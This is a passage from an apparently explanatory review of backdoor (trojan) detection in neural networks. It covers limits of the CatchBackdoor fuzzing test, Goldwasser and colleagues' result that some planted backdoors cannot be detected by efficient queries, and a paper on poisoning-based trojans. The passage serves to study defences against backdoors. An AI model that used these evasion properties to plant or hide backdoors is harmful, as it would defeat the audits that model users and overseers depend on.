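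The study used one language model and two datasets with two classes each, so its numbers don't carry over to image classifiers. But it points to a gap in the evidence for CatchBackdoor. Jin and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples but didn't systematically vary the intensity of training. In their threshold study and main comparison, they used only trojans that worked more than 90% of the time. It would be useful to repeat the fuzzing on trojaned models trained at several intensities and on clean models trained in the same ways.

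Jin and colleagues tested CatchBackdoor against attackers who knew how it works, and report label-change rates above 85%, with 1,000 test inputs per measurement and *k* raised from 3 to 5. The same researchers designed the test and the attacks, so this isn't an independent check. They also don't report rates for clean models at *k* = 5, so the high rates could come partly from following more neurons.

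### Trojans that no efficient query can reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if one-way functions exist, every classifier has a trojaned version that no efficient test can distinguish from the original by submitting inputs and reading outputs. A better search or a better count might fix all the misses described so far, but it could not reveal these trojans efficiently. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

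The theorem applies directly to tests such as Model X-ray, which use only predicted labels. The trojaned model will almost certainly give the same labels as its clean counterpart, however cleverly the auditor chooses the inputs. Patch attacks such as BadNets have no such guarantee, and several tests detect them fairly reliably.

The tester reads the weights in CatchBackdoor, so it isn't a black-box test. Two networks can give the same label for every input that anyone can find and still differ internally. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this difference from someone who examines the weights, so their black-box theorem doesn't rule out detection by a test that reads them.

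With this trojan, no efficient procedure that lacks the attacker's secret key can find an input on which the trojaned and original models disagree, even if it has the weights. Fuzzing is such a procedure. Suppose an auditor fuzzes the trojaned model and 80% of the test inputs receive one label. The original model would almost certainly give those inputs the same labels, so the high rate would reflect an ordinary weakness that both models share. The auditor would have flagged a trojaned model without finding its trojan. To detect the trojan itself, the auditor would have to find suspicious structure in the weights instead of counting labels.

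Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, that an efficient tester can't recognize the trojan even with the complete weights and training data. But they proved it only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and randomly chosen features, under further cryptographic or computational assumptions. The result doesn't cover the deep image classifiers on which Jin and colleagues tested CatchBackdoor, and it remains open whether a similar result can be proved for them.

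These theorems don't address a weakness of trojans planted by mislabeling training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that a training procedure that plants such a trojan also learns the rule for what counts as a trigger. Someone with as many labeled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the rule about as accurately as the trojaned model did. An attacker therefore can't use mislabeled examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

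This result limits how well an attacker can hide the trigger rule, but it helps an auditor only after somebody has collected triggered inputs, for instance while investigating an attack. An auditor of a downloaded model usually has none. Kaneko also restricts the result to reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a trojan exists.
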